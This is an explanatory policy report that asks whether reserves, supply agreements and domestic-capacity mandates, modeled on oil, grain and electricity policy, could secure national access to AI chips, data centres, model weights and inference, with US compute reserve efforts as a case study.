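# Strategic reserves, guaranteed supply and self-sufficiency policies for AI compute and model access

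## Security of supply, compute and model access: the basic ideas

Security of supply is the aim of keeping essential goods available when markets, suppliers or transport routes fail. Governments developed most of its methods for food and fuel, and many still combine stores of grain and oil with long-term import contracts and support for domestic producers. Some now want similar protection for compute, meaning the chips, data centres, power and operators that train and run AI models, and for access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A few companies, most of them American, supply both. The United States has already used export rules to interrupt that supply, most visibly in June 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to withdraw its two most advanced models.

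### Three tools from food and energy policy

A reserve is goods or capacity that a government holds back, or contracts for in advance, to use when normal supply fails. It suits short interruptions, such as a blocked shipping lane or a bad harvest. The stock runs down as people use it, so a reserve gives a country weeks or months for the usual supply to recover or for officials to find another source.

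In a guaranteed-supply agreement, a supplier or its government promises to keep delivering, with stated conditions and remedies. Buyers want one when the goods exist but they are unsure of the supplier, who may turn hostile, favor other customers or come under political pressure at home. The agreement's value depends on what the supplier would lose by breaking it.

A domestic-capacity mandate is a law, quota or subsidy that makes production take place at home or under national control. Governments use it when their dependence on foreign supply would outlast a stockpile or supply contract. It is slow and usually expensive, and it can shift the dependence further up the supply chain. For example, a fertiliser plant built for food security may run on imported gas.

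Whether any of these tools works for AI depends on which part of AI supply a government wants to protect. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, but four broader layers are enough for comparing policies: chips, data centres with their power, model weights, and inference (running a finished model to answer requests) bought as a service. Three questions apply to each layer: whether anyone can store it, how fast it loses value in storage, and who can cut it off. Oil does well on all three because it keeps for years underground, burns just as well afterwards, and comes from many sellers.

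### Chips

An accelerator is a specialised chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does most of the calculation in AI. Its supply chain depends on a few companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory they use, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with authority over any of these firms can stop deliveries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. Restrictions of this kind can block new shipments, but chips already installed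 keep running.

Chips are physically easy to store, and they last. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects replacement records from Delta, a cluster at the US supercomputing centre NCSA. Delta's operators replaced six cards in all, an annual rate of 0.36% for Nvidia's A100 chips and 0.82% for the newer H100s. Google's cloud business shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, although they still worked.

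Chips lose their value at the frontier much sooner. Computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, so a buyer who waits five years gets roughly four times as much for the same money. Epoch AI also measured how long each chip design stayed in use for training the largest models. The median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last top-ten model trained on it was 3.9 years. That median comes from only five designs, which ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. The true figure is probably a little lower, because models are published some time after training ends.

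A stockpile also becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power as new chips are installed. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's installed stock grows at that pace, a stockpile equal to 10% of it today will equal 4% in a year and 1.6% in two, even if no chips fail.

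However, old chips can stay valuable for years. During the 2026 shortage, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported strong demand for the H100, a 2022 design, because it still offered the best price-performance for some training work. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, has signed contracts into 2029 for A100 chips, which date from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Chips too old to help train a rival to the leading models can evidently still answer requests, and people pay more for them when chips are scarce, which is when a reserve would matter. But Zeoli finds that a GPU earns most in its early years, so a government that keeps new chips idle in a warehouse until a shortage gives up their most valuable years.

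### Data centres and power

Stored AI chips are useful only if there is somewhere to run them. Each chip needs about a kilowatt of power, as well as cooling that an ordinary server hall may not be able to provide. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, which GPU clusters now commonly exceed. A country that stockpiled modern accelerators without building liquid-cooled halls for them would be unable to use them.

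A big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, the policy writer Anton Leicht said in an interview with the careers research organisation 80,000 Hours. The wait for a grid connection can be far longer. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites West London, where a cluster of data centres helped use up the grid's capacity and some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for power.

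Investors also value speed. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that a one-year delay would cost it more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. Doubling the price of its electricity would cost less. A government that wants more capacity at home may therefore achieve more with quick permits and grid connections than with cheap power.

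A data centre owner can hold capacity in reserve by keeping finished, powered space unused, much as a utility keeps a spare power station. This space holds its value better than chips because the building and its grid connection remain useful when the processors need replacing.

The host country can cut off supply through its control of the grid and permits, and the operator can do so through its control of the machines. Liu and Turobov separately record where firms have their headquarters and where production takes place. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, and Vietnamese territory hosts four. Neither headquarters nor production alone gives a government control, since a foreign parent company can order its local subsidiary to stop serving someone.

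### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. The weights are a large computer file, so they cost very little to copy and store, and they do not wear out.

Who can cut off access to a model depends on whether its developer has published the weights. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell only access to the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall those copies. *Tokenpolitik*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that many American companies have begun to experiment with Chinese open models on American platforms. A Chinese ban on further releases would not disable the copies already on those platforms.

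Stored model weights fall behind newer models. Leicht estimates in *Cut Off* (May 2026) that the "fast followers" among developers are six to nine months behind the frontier. If so, a government that secured a copy of the world's best model would see equally good models become generally available within a year. Its copy would still work as well as it did at first, which may be enough for translating documents or sorting tax records, but it would be a poor defence against an attacker with a newer model.

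A stored model also needs chips to run on, and older ones may be good enough. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from Ornn, a company that publishes compute prices, estimates that running open models on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. A token is the unit of text that models read and write, often a word or part of one. The estimate assumes the machines are always in use, but a standby reserve would be idle most of the time, so its tokens would cost much more.

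### Why nobody can stockpile tokens

Most users of frontier AI hold neither chips nor model weights. They send requests over the internet to a model on someone else's machines and pay by the token or by subscription. Leicht's 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions* argues that buying AI this way differs from importing energy in a way that matters greatly for security, because a country can store oil and gas but "can't stockpile AI tokens".

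His reasoning starts from the fact that a model produces each token when a request arrives, using compute at that moment, and the token is useful only as part of the answer to that request. Nobody can produce next month's answers today, because nobody knows next month's questions. Customers therefore have no stock to draw on when the service stops, and the damage begins at once. A government with an oil reserve can use the weeks it lasts to negotiate or find other sellers, but it has no such interval when it loses inference, and if it has to build its own replacement, a data centre takes 18 to 24 months.

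The argument has limits, because some work can be done before a crisis. A ministry can have its archive translated or its software checked for flaws in advance and use the results later. Cruzes classes such batch jobs as the most tolerant of delay. Customers may also be able to switch to another supplier's model within days, in which case the harm depends on how much better the lost model was. Neither point helps a hospital or bank that needs answers to new questions every minute from the only model that is good enough. For these users, a government can keep the means of producing tokens ready, in the form of powered chips with model weights loaded on them. An inference reserve therefore resembles spare generating capacity in an electricity system more than a tank of oil.

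Inference is also the layer where the most parties can cut off access. The developer or the cloud company hosting the model can refuse a customer, and either company's government can order it to do so. They may have reasons other than hostility. In *Cut Off*, Leicht points out that every extra user of a frontier model takes up scarce computing power, whereas another copy of an office program costs its maker almost nothing. Developers short of chips therefore have reason to ration access. They may also restrict it for security reasons, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it offered Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to a short list of mostly American companies.

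| Layer | Can it be stored? | How fast does it lose value? | Who can cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | About four years at the frontier; longer for ordinary use | Designers, TSMC, makers of memory and equipment, and their governments, for new deliveries only |
| Data centres and power | Only as finished space left idle | Slowly; the building outlasts its chips | The host government, the grid operator, the facility's owner |
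| Model weights | Yes, as a file | Others catch up in six to nine months | The developer if closed; nobody once published |
| Inference as a service | No | Nothing to keep; the buyer gets new versions while access lasts | The developer, the cloud host and their governments |

### What governments mean by sovereignty

Policies for any of these layers now tend to be called AI sovereignty. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI, not as literal autarky. It concludes that almost no country can be self-sufficient across the whole chain, because the bottlenecks are spread over minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people. It instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer,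 fixes those it can and spreads the rest over several partners.

Sovereignty covers control over at least four things. Control of data means determining where records are stored and whose courts can demand them. Control of compute means deciding which jobs run on which machines. Control of a model means holding its weights, and so being able to change it or keep it running after the developer stops supporting it. Control of rules means deciding what AI companies may do in a country's territory. A country can have one of these and lack the others. Cruzes separates legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, ownership, compliance) from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to run systems within real limits of power, cooling and networks. A state with its own data and models, and strict laws about both, may still be unable to run anything if its power grid has no spare capacity.

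"Sovereignty" has meant different things in different places. China built its idea of "cyber sovereignty", set out in a 2010 white paper, around state control of the internet. The European Union's "digital sovereignty" has more to do with choice and agency for society as a whole. Tanner and colleagues find four motives for AI sovereignty: security and continuity, economic gain, models that fit local language and law, and influence over international rules. Each leads to a different policy. A defence ministry worried about continuity wants servers on its own soil, while an industry ministry may want officials to buy from local firms, a purchasing preference that may do nothing for security of supply. Both can call their plan sovereignty. Foreign suppliers can use the term too. According to CSIS, Huawei uses sovereignty as a selling point when it offers governments packages of data centres,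 chips, software and maintenance.

Leicht's essay on data centres distinguishes four goals for domestic compute. A country may want enough for a few sensitive uses, such as running the power grid; enough for all its domestic inference; enough to train specialised models; or enough to train frontier models. These goals call for different chips and different levels of security. In 2025 he thought most of the middle powers buying accelerators were not clearly aiming at any of them. He was also sceptical of full domestic inference, because a country that reached it would still have to import new chips and models.

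### How much compute the United States and China have

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share less than a fifth. The American share is rising, and was 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news story on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

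These figures count chips by location, and counting them by owner gives a different picture. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Including those could change the number considerably. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips equal in power to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, though the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese customers can also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI notes is generally permitted under US rules, so they use more than either measure shows.

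Most American allies are far behind both countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI chip cluster in operation.

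## Oil, grain and electricity: how reserves work and what they cost

Most proposals for a compute reserve are modeled on oil reserves. Governments have stored more oil than any other good and have the fullest records on it. Grain is harder to store because it spoils. Electricity is most like inference because suppliers have to produce both at the moment of use.

### The oil embargo and the American reserve

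In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and other countries that they accused of supporting Israel in that month's war. The price of crude roughly quadrupled, from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12, before the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974. Importing countries, which had no common stock to draw on, bid against one another for the oil that remained. Sixteen of them founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 to coordinate their response to the next disruption, and in 1975 Congress created the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

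The reserve holds crude oil in 60 caverns carved out of underground salt at four sites in Texas and Louisiana. Operators release the oil by pumping water into the bottom of a cavern, which pushes the oil out through the top. The reserve is designed to release 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days, starting within 13 days of an order. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), a review by the audit office of Congress, found that the actual rate was much lower. In December 2025 the Department of Energy estimated it at 2.7 million barrels a day, because construction had closed one site and two others were short of oil. More than a quarter of the stock was inaccessible.

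The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve peaked at nearly 727 million barrels in 2010 and held 413 million at the end of 2025. By 16 October 2026 it was down to 282.7 million, the lowest since 1982, according to Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). Occhino (2026) reports in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* that it will hold about 243 million once the current release is fully delivered.

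The president decides when to release oil in an emergency. Unless the supply interruption is severe, the law limits sales to 30 million barrels over 60 days (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The energy secretary can also lend oil to companies, which later return it with extra barrels as a premium. The Energy Department is carrying out the 2026 release this way, which spares the government a large bill. Before the war, filling the reserve would have taken another 250 million barrels. GAO cites an estimate of about $20 billion to buy them, and Congress had provided $171 million.

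Congress can order sales too, and it has often done so for reasons unrelated to oil supply. Between 2017 and 2023 it had the department sell 119 million barrels to pay for other federal spending. As of May 2026 the law required the sale of another 92.6 million barrels by 2031, while the administration was planning to fill the reserve to capacity. Neither Congress nor the department has set a target size. Legislators who need money are tempted to sell a stock worth tens of billions of dollars, and they could be tempted to sell a valuable compute reserve for the same reason.

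### The 90-day rule and joint releases

An IEA member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports in the previous year. A country with net imports of one million barrels a day therefore needs 90 million barrels in storage. Governments may count company stocks as well as their own, and many meet the rule by making refiners and importers hold a minimum quantity. The United States now exports more petroleum than it imports, so the rule no longer requires it to hold any stocks, but the IEA still asks it to supply over 40% of any joint release.

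IEA members have released oil stocks together six times: in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022, and in March 2026, when the war with Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz. The 2026 release is by far the largest. Members promised 400 million barrels, and initial country pledges totaled 426 million, according to the IEA (2026). The United States offered 172 million and Japan 80 million. Of the total, 280 million came from government stocks. Another 119 million came from companies, which could sell more because their governments lowered the minimum stocks they had to hold. Canada and Mexico offered extra production.

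Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reported that members had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October and agreed to deliver the remaining 100 million quickly. The releases averaged roughly 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months, compared with the 20 million or so that passed through the strait each day before the war.

By then the worst shortage was of diesel. The wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries, and diesel prices reached records in many markets. On 7 October IEA members agreed to release diesel first, according to *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026). The American contribution was all crude, which is of little use to a country without refineries to process it.

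### What the releases did to prices

| Year | Cause | US release (million barrels) | Oil prices around the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | 17.3 | Fell by about a third in one day |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 11.0 | Slid from about $70 to $60 in two months |
| 2011 | War in Libya | 30.6 | Fell about 6% in a day, then recovered within two weeks |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 180.0 | Fell from over $100 to under $90 in six months |
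| 2026 | War with Iran | 172 planned | Peaked at $118 three weeks after the announcement |

Prices usually fell after a release, but it is hard to say how much of the fall the release caused. The 1991 drop came on the first day of the air war against Iraq, when traders also learned that the attack was going well and that Saudi oil fields were safe. The 2011 release is a cleaner test because fewer other events happened that day, but its effect soon faded.

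The US Treasury estimated that the American release in 2022 on its own made gasoline 13 to 31 cents a gallon cheaper than it would otherwise have been, and that the joint release saved drivers 17 to 42 cents a gallon. The Treasury was part of the administration that ordered the sale, but the range is at least plausible for a release of about a million barrels a day.

Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from near $60 a barrel at the start of 2026 to $118.35 on 31 March, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026). The American barrels were only starting to flow by then. Prices later eased as tankers returned, and by November Gulf exports were above 80% of their pre-war level, according to Pan's *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (2026). Brent was still at $93 on 4 December. The reserves did not prevent a price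 shock, though they probably made it smaller. The IEA said in March that reopening the strait mattered more than the stocks.

### Grain: stocks that have to keep moving

Grain loses quality in storage, so a grain authority sells its oldest stock every year and replaces it from the new harvest. China's rules for its central reserve call for replacing 20 to 30% of the grain each year, which renews the whole stock every three to five years. The authority usually loses money on this, because old grain sells for less than new grain costs.

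China keeps the size of its stocks secret. The US Department of Agriculture forecast in late 2021 that by mid-2022 the country would hold about 69% of the world's maize stocks, 60% of its rice and 51% of its wheat, though it has less than a fifth of the world's people. Not all of this was planned. From 2007 to 2016 the government bought maize at a guaranteed price, which ended up far above the world price. Farmers grew more, food companies bought cheaper imports, and the state was left with well over 200 million tonnes, which it spent years selling off.

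India's state-owned Food Corporation buys wheat and rice from farmers at guaranteed prices and supplies cheap or free grain to about 800 million people. Its seasonal minimum stock rises from about 21 million tonnes in April to 41 million in July, after the wheat harvest. Because it supplies so much grain every month, it rotates its stock as part of its ordinary work. A compute reserve that ran public research jobs in normal times would have the same advantage over one that stood idle.

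### How export bans spread a shortage

Even a country with large stocks may stop exporting when it fears a shortage. The world's rice harvest was a record in 2007, but wheat and fuel prices were rising. That October, India restricted rice exports to protect its own consumers, and Vietnam, Egypt and others followed. Importers reacted by buying more than they needed, and the Philippines held a series of large tenders at rising prices. In the United States, Sam's Club limited customers to four large bags each. The price of Thai export rice rose from about $330 a tonne in autumn 2007 to around $1,000 in spring 2008.

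An export ban lowers prices at home, and an importer that expects more bans is right to buy early, but together these actions turned nervousness in the market into a crisis. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later estimated that governments' attempts to shield their own consumers caused about 45% of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and about 30% of the rise in wheat prices.

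The panic ended after news spread in May 2008 that Japan might send the Philippines some of its large stock of imported rice, which it did not want to sell at home. Prices began to fall before Japan had shipped any. Traders had been holding rice because they expected prices to rise, and the prospect of new supply gave them a reason to sell.

India did much the same again in July 2023, when it banned exports of ordinary white rice. It supplied about 40% of world rice exports, and its public stocks were around three times the required minimum. Thai rice prices rose from about $535 a tonne to about $650 within weeks, the highest since 2008. So a large reserve in an exporting country may do nothing for the countries that buy from it. The same risk applies to AI, because one country hosts most of the compute and would serve its own users first if chips ran short.

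### A regional reserve and self-sufficiency targets

Thirteen Asian countries set up the ASEAN Plus Three Emergency Rice Reserve, in force since 2012, to pool the risk of a shortage. They have promised 787,000 tonnes of rice, about one day's consumption for the thirteen. China promised 300,000 tonnes, Japan 250,000, South Korea 150,000 and the ten countries then in ASEAN 87,000. Each country stores and controls its own share, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency owns the nuclear fuel in the bank it set up in Kazakhstan. The rice reserve has been useful for relief after typhoons and floods, when one member needs help and the others do not, but it has not been tested in a year when all of them are short.

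Self-sufficiency targets protect a country from foreign export bans, usually at a high price. From around 1980, Saudi Arabia paid its farmers several times the world price for wheat, and within about a decade it was one of the largest exporters. The crop used up ancient groundwater that rain does not replace, and in 2008 the government began to phase out its purchases.

### Electricity: paying for capacity that stands ready

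Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second. Batteries and pumped water can store some electricity for a few hours, but no country can store enough for a winter. Grid operators therefore keep spare generating capacity. They run some plants below full output so they can make up the loss within minutes if a large plant fails, and they make sure there are enough other plants to meet the year's highest demand.

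Electricity planners usually measure spare capacity by the reserve margin, which is available capacity minus expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. A grid with 115 gigawatts of available capacity and an expected peak of 100 gigawatts has a margin of 15%. North American planners commonly aim for a margin large enough that they expect to cut customers off for lack of supply only once in ten years.

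Some of these plants may run for only a few hours a year and cannot cover their costs by selling power. Many grids therefore pay owners to keep plants available and penalise those that fail to deliver. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, from New Jersey to Illinois, sets this payment by auction. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024. For the year starting June 2027 it reached the auction's ceiling of $333.44, and PJM still fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its target, mainly because of forecast demand from data centres. At that price, keeping one megawatt available for a year costs about $122,000.

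Cutting demand can be cheaper than adding supply. Utilities have long sold power at a discount to factories that agree to be disconnected first in an emergency. Texas went further in 2025 by requiring new users of 75 megawatts or more, mostly data centres, to be able to shut down when the grid is about to cut off ordinary customers. An inference provider could offer a similar discount to customers whose jobs can wait if they agree to lose service first. This would free chips for hospitals without anyone buying more.

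Spare capacity fails when one cause disables all of it. In February 2021 Texas nominally had enough power plants, but a cold spell froze gas wells, pipelines and plants across the state at the same time. The grid operator ordered cuts of up to 20 gigawatts, and more than 4.5 million homes lost power. Standby data centres would have the same weakness if they all depended on one foreign company's software.

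### What a reserve costs and when it pays

The yearly cost of a reserve is:

holding cost = value × (interest rate + rate of loss of value) + storage and upkeep

The interest is what the government pays on the money tied up in the stock, or could save by selling the stock and repaying debt. A reserve pays for itself if its yearly holding cost is less than the yearly chance of a disruption multiplied by the loss the reserve would avoid.

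Oil in the reserve should be valued at today's price, because that is what the government gives up by not selling it. The price was $93 a barrel on 4 December 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Oil inches up after more than 2% drop* (2026), though the government paid an average of only $29.70, according to the Department of Energy's *SPR Quick Facts*. We assume an interest rate of 4.5%. Crude keeps for decades underground, so it loses almost no value apart from market swings. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives a 2026 budget of $206 million for running the reserve, or about 50 cents for each of the 413.5 million barrels it held at the end of 2025.

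Holding one barrel then costs $93 × 0.045 + $0.50, or about $4.70 a year, and holding the whole stock costs $1.9 billion a year. Interest makes up nearly nine-tenths of that. At January's price of $60 a barrel, the cost would be $3.20. The $0.50 for upkeep is probably too low, since GAO found about $230 million of overdue maintenance and the department has asked for $295 million for 2027. Chips are far more expensive to hold than oil, mainly because they lose value.

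The chance of a disruption is harder to estimate. IEA members have released stocks together in five of the 52 years since the agency's founding, or a little under one year in ten. At that rate, the American reserve has to prevent about $20 billion of losses each time to be worth its cost. Americans use about 20 million barrels of oil a day, so a release would save them that much if it kept prices $5.50 a barrel lower for six months. The Treasury's estimate for 2022 works out to a reduction of $5.50 to $13 a barrel, if other fuels' prices fell as much as gasoline's. The reserve therefore roughly breaks even at the bottom of that range and saves well over its cost at the top.

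That comparison overstates the reserve's benefit in one way. The United States is now a net exporter, so American oil producers lose much of what American drivers save. The country as a whole gains mainly by avoiding the damage that sudden price rises do to employment and output, which is difficult to measure. On the other hand, oil has a world price, so much of the benefit goes to importers such as Japan and Germany, whose reserves help American drivers in return. A joint stock rule therefore makes sense, because without one every country could leave the expense to the others.

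The same test works for electricity. British officials have valued each megawatt-hour that customers go without at about £17,000. If the American figure is around $20,000, a megawatt of spare capacity at PJM's latest price has to prevent about six hours of blackout a year to be worth its cost. Planners who aim for one shortage in ten years are buying more protection than this calculation justifies, so either they value reliability above the British figure or they are paying too much.

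### Do public stocks displace private ones?

Critics of public reserves argue that companies would hold more stock if governments held less. A refiner pays about $5 a year to store an extra barrel. If it expects a crisis one year in ten, the barrel is worth storing only if its price will be at least $50 higher when the crisis comes. If the refiner also expects the government to release oil and lower the peak price by $10, the expected gain falls by $1 a year, and some barrels are no longer worth storing. The public reserve then increases total stocks by less than its own size, and taxpayers pay for storage that companies used to pay for.

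A public reserve can in principle lead companies to hold less oil themselves, but the effect looks small for American crude. Commercial stocks were around 350 million barrels in 1980 and around 325 million in 2009, while the public reserve grew from about 100 million to over 700 million. Even if the reserve caused the whole decline, companies cut their stocks by only about one barrel for every 25 that the government added. Most of what they hold is working stock that keeps pipelines and refineries running, so they would need it with or without a public reserve.

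Companies also have good reason to store too little for a crisis. They do not count the losses a shortage causes others, and they suspect a government will not let them profit from a shortage. When Congress created the reserve, the United States still controlled the price of domestic crude. In June 2023 India limited how much wheat traders could hold, to stop them from profiting as prices rose. Traders who have been through this will store less next time, so the public stock will have to be larger.

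Governments can reduce displacement by legally requiring companies to hold minimum stocks, as many IEA members do. They can also say in advance when they will release oil, so that companies need not fear a sale every time prices rise. GAO reports that the Department of Energy is working on fixed triggers for releases. A price trigger lets traders work out the most they can hope to earn, and if they doubt that the reserve is large enough to keep the price at the trigger level, they may rush to buy all of it. A trigger based on lost supply, such as a given number of barrels a day missing from the market, would reduce this risk.

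## The United States: from a computing reserve to strategic compute

In March 2020 American agencies, universities and technology companies formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, pooling some of their supercomputers for coronavirus research. It is probably the closest the country has come to running a compute reserve. By October 2021 the consortium had 43 members from many countries and more than 600 petaflops of computing power (600 million billion calculations a second), according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). Matching that would take roughly 18,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, measured on the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations.

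Researchers sent in proposals, and reviewers matched the good ones with suitable machines. They considered more than 180 proposals and supported over 100, on subjects such as the structure of the virus, possible drugs and the delivery of medical supplies. The consortium had a working system within a week because it borrowed the National Science Foundation's existing process for reviewing requests for computer time.

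More computers would not have solved the consortium's main problems. Its members had no formal agreements with one another, so they accepted only open, publishable research, which ruled out companies' private work on treatments. Health and disaster agencies became involved too late to help much with patient care. Research on the virus also delayed other science that used the same machines.

### The 2021 blueprint

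The council, a White House body that coordinates federal science policy, proposed a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve in October 2021. The reserve would arrange access to computers in advance with their owners, as the military does with airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, rather than buy machines and leave them idle. Airlines in that scheme promise aircraft for emergencies and in return get a share of the military's peacetime business. The Pentagon called on them for the 1991 Gulf War, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan.

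Under the blueprint, an agency buying a computer would pay for about 20% more capacity than its own work required. An agency that spent $500 million a year on computing would spend another $100 million to take part. The computer's operator could use the extra capacity for ordinary research, and in return would have to hand over a much larger share of the machine in an emergency. The central costs would be much smaller, at $2 million a year for a program office and $2 million for software to connect the different machines.

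The program office would set criteria in advance for activating the reserve. If a crisis met them, or if the office thought an unforeseen crisis deserved the same response, it would ask a separate federal oversight body for approval. The council also wanted at least one exercise a year. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, pointed out in its comments to the government that a disaster might disable the reserve's own computers.

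The government set up a pilot office with members from the Army, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. In August 2024 the office held its first exercise, which Cohen and Patel (2024) describe in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*. Twenty experts discussed two hypothetical disasters, a volcanic eruption in the Pacific Northwest and a large gas leak in Chesapeake Bay. According to IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), they had still not settled what the reserve was for and warned that agencies lacked the legal authority to cooperate through it. The last activity listed on the office's page at NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, is a workshop in March 2025.

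The pilot probably stalled because, four years after the pandemic began, no agency had an urgent need that its own computers could not meet, and a reserve for every kind of disaster had no obvious owner. The idea returned in 2026 with a customer that did have an urgent need, the military.

### Military demand during the Iran war

American forces struck about 13,000 targets in a 38-day air war against Iran in early 2026. They planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from the contractor Palantir that combines drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next and unclassified use 38%. Peak daily use rose 4,425%, to about 20 billion tokens, which implies an earlier peak of roughly 440 million.

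Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a much lower figure of 894 million tokens a day in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. He was counting only agentic workflows, in which software carries out several steps by itself. He called compute a bottleneck and said his biggest fear was failing to keep up with troops' demand for AI.

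Producing twenty billion tokens a day takes relatively little hardware. At $0.35 per million output tokens, the upper end of Ornn's estimate for open models, the hardware would cost $7,000 a day to rent. At $2.50 an hour per accelerator, that pays for fewer than 120 of them. The true number was certainly higher, because the estimate assumes that the machines are always busy and the military may use larger models. But even if its models cost ten times as much to run and it needed five times the average capacity at the busiest hour, about 6,000 accelerators would have been enough. Large commercial data centres hold many times that number.

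Maven was therefore held back by a shortage of the newest chips in places where the military can process secret data, not by the total amount of compute in the country.

### The intelligence agencies' missing chips

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for the intelligence agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the story as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Congress still had to provide the money, but the administration was moving $800 million from other programmes to get some capacity sooner.

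The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks because the agencies were short of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, the combined processor and accelerator those versions require. Grace Blackwell needs liquid cooling and a great deal of power, and the agencies had budgeted too little in earlier years for buildings that could house such chips.

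Money alone could not fix this quickly. Classified networks never connect to the public internet, and most of the agencies' AI runs on Amazon's separate government cloud, in data centres with stricter security. A company cannot simply convert an ordinary data centre for this work. Agencies can run some jobs on commercial machines in the meantime, but former officials said this could expose secrets.

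### OpenAI's case for strategic compute

In a letter dated 26 May, four days after the Times published its story, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to address a shortage of "strategic compute" (Lehane, 2026). He defined this as "a dedicated, ready supply" of chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical operators for running the most advanced models. He argued that models improve within months while new capacity takes much longer to build, so the government must now secure the compute it will need later.

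Lehane compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, though he acknowledged differences. His example of success was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, its scientists could run OpenAI's o3 model securely for national security research when the model became available. The letter contains no target size, budget or rule for when the government would use the capacity.

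OpenAI would sell its models for use on such a reserve. It is one of eight companies with recent agreements to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the intelligence agencies cannot run its newest models there until they have newer chips. Congressional spending on those chips therefore makes OpenAI's products easier to sell. The shortage is still real, since officials had described it to the Times before Lehane wrote. But a company with a different product might have recommended a different remedy. Anthropic's Mythos can run on the previous generation of chips, although less efficiently, so an agency could relieve part of the shortage by choosing models that run on the chips it already has.

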